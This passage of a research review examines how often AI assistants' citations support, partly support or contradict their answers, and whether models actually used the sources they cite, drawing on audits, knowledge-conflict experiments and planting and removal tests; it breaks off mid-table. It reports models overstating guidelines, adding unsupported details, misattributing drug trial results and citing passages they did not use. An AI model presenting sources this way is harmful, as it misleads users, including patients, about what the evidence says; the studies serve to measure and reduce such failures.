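Cited pages supported about 57% of the claims, which matches the paper's corrected estimate of 56.7%. Because the sample was so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 69%. In one failure, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview told the parent to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages contained that instruction.

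Agnoli and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to grade each Overview against the physicians' rubric. Overviews with well-supported claims scored no better for accuracy and completeness than those with poorly supported ones (the correlation was 0.01). Overviews without citations earned 40% of the available points, and those with citations earned 39%. Most of the accuracy points that Overviews lost were for missing content rather than errors, and checking citations can't reveal what an answer leaves out. The weak link between support and quality might also mean that Gemini wrote many of the answers from parametric memory, but the researchers can't establish this because they didn't compare answers with and without retrieval.

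### How many of the failures are contradictions?

Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence. They built a system that answers clinical questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and tested 14 models on 222 questions. The system retrieved the same guideline sections for every model. Each model then had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. Software checked that the quotation appeared in the guideline, and a judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, decided whether the quotations for a claim supported it. Adding up the results for all 14 models gives these totals:

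| Relation of the quotations to the claim | Claims | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| support all of it | 3,902 | 55.4% |
| support part of it | 3,027 | 42.9% |
| support none of it | 118 | 1.7% |
| contradict it | 2 | 0.03% |

The judge also sorted the 3,145 claims with partial or no support by type of error. In 2,725 of them, or 39% of all cited claims, the model had added something that the quotation didn't contain. For instance, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation" to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, but its quotation gave the dose and the purpose, not the week. The other 420, or 6% of all cited claims, were overstatements. The model made a recommendation stronger in 293 cases, applied it to a wider group of patients in 115, and presented an association as a cause in 12.

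On this evidence, answers contradict their cited sources much less often than they overstate them or add details the sources don't contain. Added details outnumber contradictions by more than a thousand to one, and overstatements outnumber them by 210 to one.

The rate of contradiction in everyday products is probably higher than 0.03%. The questions came from the guidelines, so the retrieved text nearly always contained an answer, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a favourable setting. A model that must quote its evidence is also unlikely to choose a sentence that conflicts with the answer it has just written. The judge was given only the quotation, so it could not have detected a conflict elsewhere in the guideline.

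The judge may also have missed some contradictions. Two people labelled 70 cases, and their labels agreed closely with the judge's (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81). But with only two contradictions in the whole dataset, this check can't show how well the judge recognizes them. The line between contradiction and overstatement is also uncertain, since a guideline that says doctors "may" prescribe a drug arguably conflicts with an answer that says they must. Counting all 420 overstatements as contradictions would raise the rate to only 6%.

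The models usually had evidence for the details they added but quoted too little of it. The judge searched the guideline sections that the models had received and found full support for 2,453 of the partly supported claims. For Claude Opus 5, this raised the share of claims with full support from 37% to 85%. Quoting too little makes it harder for a clinician to check an answer quickly, but it is less serious than making a claim with no basis in the source.

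Vykopal and colleagues also gave their judge a "contradicted" label, but their main results combine it with "unverifiable". They found that a judge can overcount contradictions in answers about false rumours. These answers often describe the rumour first, then cite a fact-check that refutes it. A judge that treats the description as the assistant's own claim will record a contradiction, even though the answer and its source agree. They therefore put reported claims in a separate category and left it out of the scores. Anyone who counts contradictions in answers about misinformation needs a similar rule.

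Partial support is also the most common result in *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tested agents on unsolved biomedical questions. A judge compared 4,649 citations of real papers with the claims they accompanied. It rated 37% as fully supporting the claim, 47% as partially supporting it, and 16% as citing the wrong paper. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, put the share citing the wrong paper at 11%. Both judges saw only titles and abstracts, so they may have underestimated the support in the full papers.

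Current models still overstate their sources. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), six systems, including OpenAI's Astra, answered research questions and described how closely earlier papers matched them. When the systems worked from a supplied set of papers, 26 of their 38 claims of a near match (68%) failed independent checks. The sample is small, and the interval around that figure runs from 38% to 100%. The systems could often recognize the overstatements in a separate check, where they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong claims and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones.

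### Why the rates can't be compared directly

| Audit | Date of answers | Questions | Judge | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* | by April 2023 | searches on four engines | people | 74.5% of citations supported their statement |
| Tow Center | February 2025 | excerpts from 200 news articles | people | over 60% of queries answered incorrectly |
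| EBU | May–June 2025 | 30 news questions | journalists | 31% of answers had significant sourcing problems |
| Venkit and colleagues | August 2025 | 303 debate and expert questions | GPT-5 | 31% to 79% of citations supported their statement |
| Vykopal and colleagues | second half of 2025 | 100 debunked claims | Llama 3.3 70B | 74% to 86% of claims supported |
| Oumi | late 2025 and early 2026 | 4,326 searches | HallOumi++ | 37%, later 56%, of correct answers not fully supported |
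| *OpenBioRQ* | by June 2026 | unsolved biomedical questions | GLM-5.1 | 37% of citations gave full support |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2026 | 222 clinical questions | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55% of cited claims fully supported, 0.03% contradicted |
| Agnoli and colleagues | September 2026 | 3,611 health questions | HallOumi | 47% of cited claims supported, 57% after correction |
| *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* | by November 2026 | research questions | independent checks | 26 of 38 near-match claims rejected |

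The last column mixes percentages of citations, claims and whole answers. A whole answer fails more easily than a single claim because every claim in it needs support. If an answer has five claims and each independently has a 90% chance of being supported, the chance that all five are supported is 0.9⁵, or 59%. According to Zhang and colleagues, SourceCheckup, Wu and colleagues' (2025) audit of medical answers, found that half or more of the responses were not fully supported, but the share of unsupported claims could have been much smaller.

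How partial support is counted can matter even more. In the clinical audit, 55% of cited claims pass if the quotations must support every detail, and 98% pass in the same answers if partial support is enough. The result also depends on how much of the source the judge reads, as the jump from 37% to 85% for Claude Opus 5 shows.

Audits of the same product can give different results. Agnoli and colleagues compare their 47% support rate for AI Overviews with the rates in two other audits. Oumi's audit found 67% using a closely related judge, and the other found 89% using a Grok model to judge answers to simpler, non-medical questions. Question difficulty explains some of the gap, since support in Agnoli and colleagues' data fell from 52% for the simplest questions to 46% for the most complex. The rest could come from the judges, the topics or changes to the product.

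Repeating an audit with the same method gives better evidence of change over time. The BBC compared its ratings from December 2024 with those from May and June 2025. Significant sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10% of Copilot's answers and also became less common for ChatGPT and Perplexity, while Gemini stayed at about 47%. The comparison isn't exact, because the BBC tested paid versions of three of the assistants in the earlier round and free ones in the later round. In Oumi's repeated audit, the pages cited by AI Overviews gave less support to its answers after the change to Gemini 3.

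## Why would a model cite a source that denies its answer?

A model can answer with a fact it learned in training and cite a retrieved passage on the same topic that gives a different fact. Abbas and colleagues tested this by editing passages to conflict with facts a model might remember. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers they could classify kept the original fact, and the larger models cited a passage for nearly all of these. A model can also contradict its source without relying on memory, if it misreads a passage, mixes up two drugs, or draws on one document and cites another that disagrees with it.

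### The substitution test

The test works only when a value, usually a date, appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. Abbas and colleagues replaced that value with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles, and asked the question again. If the new answer contains the false value, the model took it from the passages; if it contains the original value, the model supplied it from memory, because no passage contains it any more. They excluded questions that mention the value and discarded the 19% to 24% of cases in which the answer gave neither value.

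One question was who plays Snowman in the film *Smokey and the Bandit*. The edited passages gave the year 1952 instead of 1977. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, still wrote 1977 and cited three of the passages. The date is right, but the cited passages don't contain it.

The main experiment tested six open models on 800 factual questions from the ASQA dataset, with five passages per question. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

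| Model | Answers from memory | Answers from memory with a citation | Answers from the text with a citation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 6 of 498 (1.2%) | 1 of 6 (17%) | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27 of 417 (6.5%) | 12 of 27 (44%) | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38 of 456 (8.3%) | 36 of 38 (95%) | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35 of 426 (8.2%) | 35 of 35 (100%) | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56 of 420 (13.3%) | 50 of 56 (89%) | 93% |
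| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 of 446 (15.7%) | 66 of 70 (94%) | 98% |

The four models above 1.5B parameters cited about as often when they answered from memory as when they answered from the text. In 8% to 15% of their classified answers (the two middle columns combined), they gave a fact from memory and cited a passage that lacked it. The same models could cite well, since the passage they cited contained the false value 86% to 99.5% of the time when they took that value from the text.

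A passage that lacks the answer's value doesn't always contradict the answer. A passage that gave the true date before the edit now gives a false one, which contradicts the answer, but a passage that never gave a date doesn't contradict it. The paper doesn't count the two cases separately, so 8% to 15% is an upper limit on contradictions.

The rates also depend on how far the false date is from the true one. The main experiment moved dates by 18 to 40 years. When the shift was 2 to 5 years, the share of answers from memory fell from 8.2% to 4.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 13.3% to 8.5% for the 14B model. When it was 120 to 200 years, the share rose to 16.3% and 17.6%, respectively. So the test partly measures how readily a model rejects an absurd date, which is often the right thing to do. The small shifts are closer to the errors a real page might contain.

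A model is more likely to keep the original value when it can produce that value without any passages. Qwen2.5 7B could do this in 220 cases, and it kept the original value in 13.2% of them. In the 205 cases where it couldn't, it kept the value 2.9% of the time. Even in the 220 cases, it usually followed the edited text.

The first version of the test left passage titles unedited. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give 2029 in its text, so a model that read 2016 in the title appeared to be answering from memory. Editing the titles too, and excluding questions that contained the value, reduced the rate for Qwen2.5 7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. Other substitution tests may overstate the role of memory for the same reason.

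Three people then judged 120 answers from the 14B model without seeing the test's labels. Their majority verdict matched the label in 83% of cases. Most disagreements involved answers that repeated the false date but objected to it. The test counts these answers as coming from the text, but the judges attributed them to memory. The test could also err in the other direction, because a model might use a passage and still reject the one altered date.

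The results come from models of at most 14 billion parameters, and nearly all the results concern dates and other numbers. Within the Qwen family, larger models relied on memory more, but the trend is clear only between the smallest and largest. Llama 3.1 8B relied on memory at a higher rate than a Qwen model almost twice its size, so extrapolating to current commercial assistants would be rash.

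These rates apply only when the text and the model's memory conflict. In everyday use the two usually agree, so the citation supports the answer even when the answer came from memory. If they conflicted on 2% of claims and the model kept its own version in 8% of those, it would contradict its source in 0.16% of claims. This may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues found so few contradictions in clinical answers.

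An entailment judge should catch the citations in the substitution test, because the cited passage doesn't contain the value in the answer. But the judge that Abbas and colleagues tried did no better than chance at distinguishing answers that came from memory from those that came from the text. For Qwen2.5 7B, it gave cited passages a higher average support score when the answer came from memory (0.329) than when it came from the text (0.214). The judge, a small model trained for language inference, probably missed the mismatched dates, much as GPT-4 missed small numerical differences in earlier tests. Abbas and colleagues instead suggest that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, but that can't be the reason here because none of the edited passages contained the model's date.

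### When memory wins over the text

Research on knowledge conflicts is older than assistants that cite sources, and its early results seemed inconsistent. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) tested models they had trained to answer questions from a passage. They changed a sentence about the American declaration of war in 1917 to name Taiwan instead of Germany, then asked whom the United States fought in the First World War. The model still answered Germany. Models gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases when trained on one set of questions and up to 75% when trained on another, most often on questions they had seen in training.

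Supplying more passages reduced the effect. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that when a model trained to read many passages at once gave either the original answer or the substitute, it gave the original in fewer than 3.6% of cases on one dataset and 8.5% on another.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping a name in a passage leaves signs of the edit. If an editor replaces "Washington D.C." with "London", the passage describes London as the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C., despite instructions to use the evidence. Xie and colleagues then had ChatGPT write whole passages supporting false answers. One described Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France and the home of the royal palace. Given only fluent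 passages like this, models nearly always adopted the false answer. The same models resisted the swapped names, so the difference must come from the text.

Models were more likely to keep an answer from memory when one passage supported it. With two contrary passages, ChatGPT kept its own answer 3.7% of the time and GPT-4 8.9%. With one contrary and one supporting passage, the figures were 43.0% and 65.4%. The order of the passages also mattered for some models. Llama 2 7B kept its answer in 33% of cases when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last.

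In most of these experiments the text was false. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) covers the opposite case, in which the model's memorized answer is wrong and a real document has the correct one. Open models such as Llama 2 7B kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of conflicts, depending on the model and dataset.

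*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested when models follow a document and when they keep their own answer, using about 1,300 questions on topics such as drug doses, sports records and place names. The documents contained changes ranging from small to absurd. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, while the true reference value was 30 mg. It switched to 45 mg when the document gave that figure, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. Models were also more likely to keep an answer if they had assigned it a high probability.

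| Study | Text the model received | How often it kept its own answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longpre and colleagues | one passage with a swapped name | up to 20% or 75%, depending on the training data |
| *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* | many passages | under 3.6% and 8.5% |
| Xie and colleagues | two fluent false passages | 3.7% (ChatGPT), 8.9% (GPT-4) |
| Xie and colleagues | one false passage, one that agreed with the model | 43.0% (ChatGPT), 65.4% (GPT-4) |
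| Kortukov and colleagues | a real document that corrected the model | 0.1% to 6.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | a document with an altered value, where the model was right | 21% (Llama 3) to 59% (Claude 3 Opus) |
| Wu and colleagues | a correct document, where the model was wrong | 4% to 7% |

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that these studies put models in different situations and that a different factor dominates in each. If the model sees only a document, the quality of the text matters most. If the model has both its own answer and the document to draw on, how well it knows the fact matters most. If the task specifies which source to use, the model mostly follows that instruction.

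His experiments used 450 questions about subjects ranging from obscure to famous and a one-sentence "document" that gave a false answer, such as the wrong director for a film. The table shows how often five models adopted the false answer. The first two columns cover the most famous third of the subjects, and the last covers a separate sample of 100 questions from the whole range.

| Model | Saw only the document | Had already given its own answer | Was told to use its own knowledge |
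| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

Four of the five models were much less likely to accept the document if they had already answered the question. The effect was weaker for obscure subjects, where Claude and GPT-5.5 still adopted the false answer about 95% of the time. Across all subjects, GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 98% of the time when the prompt only described its earlier answer, but 84% of the time when that answer appeared as its own earlier turn in the conversation. The second version of the prompt also included a statement that a new source contradicted the answer, so commitment to the earlier answer may not explain the whole drop.

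Instructions had the largest effect. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five adopted the false answer every time.

This accounts for much of the earlier disagreement. Longpre and colleagues and Xie and colleagues used texts of different quality, and models in Xie and colleagues' experiments relied more on memory when one passage agreed with it. But the boundaries are less sharp than the theory suggests. When Wu and colleagues gave models a single document, the models' confidence in their own answers still mattered. The subject's fame also mattered for Llama 4 Maverick, which adopted 94.7% of false answers about obscure subjects and 72.0% of those about famous ones. Jeripity Venkata didn't vary the quality of the text himself, and his questions were mostly about creative works.

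Of the experiments on memory described here, only the one by Abbas and colleagues measured citations. The others suggest when a model might keep an answer that its sources contradict. One likely case is when an assistant answers from memory and the user then asks for a source. The assistant has already committed to an answer, and if it keeps that answer despite contradictory search results, any page it cites will fail to support the answer.

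### Misreadings and mix-ups

A model can also misread a document it relies on. In Kortukov and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 7B on average kept its wrong answer from memory in 1.6% of conflicts and switched to a different wrong answer in 21.3%. The figures for Mixtral, a larger open model, were 2.2% and 20.6%. In these older models, apparent reading errors were about ten times as common as keeping the wrong answer from memory, though the automatic scorer may have rejected some correct answers.

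Memory can contribute to a misreading. In one example, a model was asked who the main performer was at a Super Bowl halftime show. It had answered Beyoncé from memory, and it gave the same answer after reading a document that named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. Kortukov and colleagues found that models kept a wrong answer more often when it also appeared somewhere in the document. When they added the wrong answer to the prompt under the words "Unrelated text", the share of wrong answers that Llama 2 7B kept rose from 1.4% to 12.5% on one dataset. Such errors are hard to classify as either memory or misreading, because a familiar name may draw the model to the wrong part of the page.

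A model can cite a source that contradicts its answer because it missed a small word or a qualification. If a page reports that a drug did not reduce strokes and the model misses the "not", the page contradicts the answer. If it misses a date, it may present last year's rule as current. If it misses a limit on scope, it may apply a result for adults with diabetes to everyone. The source may then not address the wider claim, or may contradict it if another passage excludes children.

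Knowing the relevant principle doesn't always prevent this kind of error. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) tested whether models could judge which conclusions a clinical text supports. One text reported that 8 of 20 wounds had fully healed over with new skin by day 14. Without a comparison group, this result can't show that the treatment caused the healing. Nearly all the models scored above 95% on questions that directly tested the background knowledge they needed, but average accuracy on the causal judgments was 49%. In *Position*, a paper about medical search, Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) warn that even literally accurate content from a source can mislead a patient when it appears out of context.

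A model can also attach evidence to the wrong thing. Suppose someone asks how well drug X works against a type of lung cancer, and the search returns a trial of drug Y in which tumours shrank in 45% of patients. The assistant cites this real trial but gives its 45% figure as the result for drug X. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Deceptive Grounding*, a study from the medical AI company Lunit, gave the failure that name because the answer appears well sourced.

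On a benchmark designed to provoke misattribution, 13 models made the error in 8% to 87% of cases under the hardest conditions, and extra training on medical text didn't protect them. Removing the drug-specific clinical evidence from the documents eliminated the misattributions, but the models made up claims instead. In a deployed system, the error rate was 7.8% across 740 pairs of drugs and diseases, and 13.6% for recently approved drugs. The deployed figure is a better guide to ordinary use, although it describes only one system.

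Citation checks can miss this error if they confirm the 45% without checking which drug it belongs to. A separate check that the evidence concerns the right drug found 98.7% of the misattributions, and 97.0% of the cases it flagged were real. In most such cases the source probably has no information on drug X. It contradicts the answer only if it also reports a different result for that drug.

Ambiguous names and unstated circumstances cause similar mix-ups. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) gives the example of the name George Washington, which can refer to the first American president or a jazz trombonist born in 1907. Another example is the question of which COVID-19 vaccine "our government" authorized first, which has different answers in different countries. A page about one country can appear to contradict an answer about another, even though both are correct.

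### Retrieved documents that disagree with one another

Search results often contain more than one answer to the same question. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) collected up to ten Google results for each of about 1,500 questions that should have a single factual answer. For about 25% of the questions, annotators found at least two different answers in the results. For instance, a search for the release date of Kendrick Lamar's first album returned pages that pointed to 2003, 2011 and the end of the 2010s.

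The study counts any difference between answers as a conflict, so some of the pages it counts as conflicting may be compatible. Only one annotator judged each question, and agreement with an expert on a sample of 50 was moderate (kappa 0.615). Even if the true rate of conflict is somewhat lower, an assistant that reads ten pages will regularly find disagreements among them.

When retrieved pages disagree, a model can take its answer from one and cite another. If it takes 2011 from one page about Lamar and cites the page that gives 2003, the citation contradicts the answer even though the answer came from a retrieved document. It might also cite both pages after the same sentence, so that one supports the date and the other contradicts it. Disagreement between pages also gives the model's memory more influence, as Xie and colleagues' experiment with mixed passages showed. The model may choose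 the page that matches its memory, so that both memory and a document contribute to the answer.

### When the model is right and the source is wrong

In the *Smokey and the Bandit* example, the model gave the true date and the passages didn't. Following the passages would have improved the citation but made the answer worse. Abbas and colleagues also report the reverse. After they changed the first iPhone's release date to 1967, the model wrote that Apple had released it on 29 June 1967 and cited two of the edited passages. A check for citation correctness would pass the false iPhone date and ought to fail the true film date.

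Training or instructing models to follow their sources more closely would therefore also make them more likely to repeat the sources' errors. In Wu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o replaced a correct answer with the document's wrong one in 61% of cases. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) found that fabricated evidence could lead models, including GPT-5, to accept false claims. But relying on memory can also produce errors. Liu and Roth give the example of a model whose memory lists Andy Jassy as the head of Amazon Web Services, while a newer document correctly names Matt Garman.

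When the model has good reason to reject what the source contains, its error is in the citation. A citation with no comment implies that the page supports the statement. An accurate answer would state the disagreement, such as "The film came out in 1977, although the retrieved page gives 1952." The citation then shows where the other date came from, and the reader can look for a third source.

Some models point out that a source conflicts with their own answer without being trained to do so in the test. Qwen2.5 14B gave both dates and objected to the source in 140 cases, about a quarter of its total. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it repeated the passages' date of 2029 but added that this "could be an error in the provided information". About four-fifths of its objections concerned ordinary years that conflicted only with the model's memory, rather than impossible future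 dates. It still objected in 43 cases when the false dates were just 2 to 5 years off. In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B gave both dates and objected 5 times and Qwen2.5 7B once, so a model that can recall the correct date won't necessarily tell the reader that its source has a different one.

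## Did the model use the source it cites?

Researchers can test whether a model used the source it cites by changing the documents and running the model again. The substitution test changes a fact to find out whether the answer came from memory, but it can't show why the model chose a particular citation. In a planting test, researchers copy words from the answer into a passage the model didn't cite and check whether the citation moves there. In a removal test, they delete the cited source and check whether the answer changes. In planting tests, a few copied words attracted a citation in about 2% to 57% of cases, depending on the model and the setup. Neither planting nor removal tests have yet shown how often assistants cite sources they didn't use.

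### The planting test

If a model cites a passage because it used it, adding an irrelevant passage shouldn't change the citation as long as the answer stays the same. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of their 2024 paper. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained for RAG, and questions that real users had typed into a search engine. The test has four steps:

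1. The model answers a question from five Wikipedia passages and marks which words in its answer come from which passages. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answered "Carl Weathers" and cited passages 1 and 2.
2. The researchers add the cited words to another passage. In this case, they put "Carl Weathers" at the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in its input.
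4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for the same words. Here it cited passages 1 and 2 and the Nixon passage.

They tried this with three kinds of passage:

| Passage that received the words | Trials | Old statement reappeared | Model cited the altered passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| random, from the search results for another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
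| relevant, but not cited in the first answer | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| cited in the first answer for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The percentages count only the answers in which the old statement reappeared, which were 63% to 70% of the total. Wallat and colleagues discarded the rest because they couldn't compare citations for different statements. If we count every discarded answer as one where the citation didn't move, the rates fall to 9%, 39% and 35%.

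An altered passage might contain enough information to answer the question, which would make the new citation reasonable. To check, Wallat and colleagues took the cases in which the model had cited the altered passage and gave it that passage alone. The model produced its old statement in only 14% to 21% of them. It did so more often when given the passages it had originally cited, but the difference was smaller than one would expect. In the group of relevant but uncited passages, the model produced the statement in 111 of 273 cases from all its original sources, compared with 57 from the altered passage. So the altered passages were usually poor evidence, but the model's answers also changed a lot whenever its input changed.

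### Adding a control

In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5 7B, one of the small models that Abbas and colleagues used for the substitution test. They added a control, because a model might cite the altered passage even without the planted words. They define the attributable rate as

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted).

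The model had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. From each cited sentence, Khan and Bhuyan took the four consecutive words with the most characters and added them to another passage. In one example, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

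Their main measure uses passages that the search returned but the model didn't cite. The control rate for these is zero by design, because removing the planted words restores the original input, and the model always gives the same output for the same input because it picks the most probable word at each step. They had to measure the control rate for random passages, each of which replaced one of the original five. Qwen2.5 7B cited an unaltered random passage in only 5 of 1,987 cases.

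The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The researchers selected only passages that the model already cited, so the control rate is 100% if a citation anywhere in the answer counts. By the same count, the model cited the altered passage in 79% to 90% of cases, so planting appears to have reduced citations by 10 to 21 percentage points. Without the control, those rates would look like very frequent post-rationalization. When the researchers counted only citations for the sentence that supplied the words, the attributable rate was 11% to 20%. Wallat and colleagues also matched citations to statements, so this sampling problem doesn't explain their 55%.

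The table shows the attributable rates for uncited passages. The first column of results is for Qwen2.5 7B, and the others are for three search agents that other groups had trained from it:

| Dataset | Qwen2.5 7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
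| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

All four models had much lower rates on RAGTruth. Its passages come from the wider web and its answers are longer, but Khan and Bhuyan couldn't tell which difference mattered.

### Search agents trained to answer correctly

The three agents learned to search by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Their reward came mainly from an automatic check of the final answer, and no part of it depended on the citations. This training might still improve citations if it taught the agents to read their sources more carefully.

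Khan and Bhuyan found no sign of this. None of the agents did detectably better than Qwen2.5 7B on any of the four datasets. R-Search had a higher rate on all of them, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, where it was 3.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8), and it was no longer significant under a looser scoring rule.

The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. This is a large change when the starting rate is 14%, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. On Natural Questions, for example, the confidence interval for Search-R1 runs from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse. The RAGTruth results are more precise and rule out all but very small improvements there.

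The agents were also trained to run several searches in their own format, but here they received five fixed passages and had to answer immediately. Search-R1 output "I don't know" for 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5 7B. Fixing the passages made the comparison fair, but the agents might cite differently when they choose their own sources. The study also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of additional training on search data, because it didn't include a model that had only the additional training.

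### Why one study found 57% and the other 14%

These figures come from the most similar conditions in the two studies, in which the researchers planted words in an uncited passage and asked questions from Natural Questions. The studies still differ in several ways that could affect the rate:

- **Model.** Command R+ is about 14 times the size of Qwen2.5 7B, and Cohere trained it specifically to cite documents.
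- **Planted words.** Command R+ marks the words that each citation covers, which are often a name such as "Carl Weathers". Qwen2.5 doesn't, so Khan and Bhuyan chose words by length and could get a less important part of the sentence.
- **Choice of passage.** Wallat and colleagues used uncited passages that Command R+ had itself rated as relevant. Khan and Bhuyan used any retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited for the sentence.
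- **Scoring.** Wallat and colleagues dropped answers in which the old statement didn't reappear, while Khan and Bhuyan kept every case.
- **Number of citations.** Command R+ cited three passages per statement on average, so it could add the altered passage and keep its original citations, as it did for Carl Weathers. Qwen2.5 could cite only one, so it had to give up the original.

The last difference may be the most important, since adding a citation is a smaller error than replacing a good one with a bad one. Scoring explains less than half of the gap, because counting the discarded answers as unmoved would only lower the 57% figure to 39%. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

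Wallat and colleagues summarize their result as "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". That figure is the highest of three rates from one model, measured after researchers had altered the passages and discarded about a third of the answers, so it isn't a rate for ordinary citations. The 14% isn't a general rate either, since the same model's rate on RAGTruth was 2.9%.

### What a moved citation shows

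Khan and Bhuyan's experiment shows that planting four words can change about one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions, but they conclude that about one in seven is unfaithful. Before the researchers planted the words, the model cited the article about Heath Ledger, which supports the answer and may well be where the model found it. The bad citation appeared only after they altered the cartoon passage.

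A citation that stays in place can also be unfaithful. A model could answer from memory and then look for a passage whose meaning fits, and planted words might not change which passage it picks. The planting test therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

A moved citation also doesn't show that the answer came from memory. The model may have read Ledger's name in the article and then attached the wrong passage number. That explanation is quite plausible for Qwen2.5 7B, which followed the text in about 92% of the classified answers in the substitution test. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their own test. It assumes that planting words doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer, which they couldn't verify without examining the model's internal states.

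The model might also move its citation because it is following instructions. The prompt tells it to answer only from the numbered passages, and after the planting, the altered passage contains words from the answer. Khan and Bhuyan accept that this is possible, but they didn't check by hand how often this explanation fits.

It fits their own example rather well. In the cartoon passage, Batman tells Robin to look out for the Joker, and the planted words "Heath Ledger plays the" come soon afterwards. A reader could take this as a garbled statement that Ledger plays the Joker. But nothing in the Nixon passage connects Carl Weathers with *Rocky*, so it is hard to see how citing it could be reasonable.

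Models also seem to do more than match words, because planting words in a relevant passage worked better than planting them in a random one. Command R+ cited 57% of relevant passages and 12% of random ones. For Qwen2.5 7B, the attributable rates on HAGRID were 14.8% for relevant passages and 7.6% for random ones. In a relevant passage, the planted words and the surrounding text may together look like evidence. Random passages are therefore a better test of word matching, and both studies found some word matching in them, at rates from 2% to 12%.

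*CITECHOICE* (2026), an audit of AI search agents, found that reformatting the text of 113 sources as lists, without changing the words or their order, shifted citations by 6.7 percentage points. A change in citations after an edit can therefore reflect a source's layout as well as its content.

Combining the planting and substitution tests could distinguish between some of these explanations. Researchers could first replace Ledger's name with another actor's throughout the article. If the model gives the new name, it must have taken the answer from the text rather than from memory. They could then plant words from that answer in the cartoon passage. If the citation moves to that passage, the model has taken its answer from one passage and cited another.

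Neither study planted words in a passage that contradicts the answer. The results make it plausible that shared words could lead a model to cite such a passage, as in the example of the page about the Sydney Harbour Bridge, but the contradiction might make the model less likely to cite it.

### Removing the cited source

A removal test measures changes in the answer instead of the citation. *SelfCite* (2025) uses two scores: necessity is how much a statement's probability falls when the cited sentences are removed, and sufficiency is how much its probability changes when only those sentences remain. Suppose a statement has probability 0.9 given all the documents, 0.3 without the cited sentences, and 0.8 with the cited sentences alone. In plain probabilities, necessity is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. Their sum is 0.5, a high score, because the cited sentences account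 for most of the model's confidence.

Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026), in *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, found that removing cited sources can do serious damage to answers. Their agents explored a knowledge graph, opening entries for people, films and other things, and then answered a question and cited the entries that supported the answer. The researchers left out questions that the underlying model, Mistral Small 4, could answer unaided. This left 25 questions. They then deleted the cited entries and ran each agent again:

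| Agent | Original accuracy | Cited entries removed | Random uncited material removed | Only cited entries kept |
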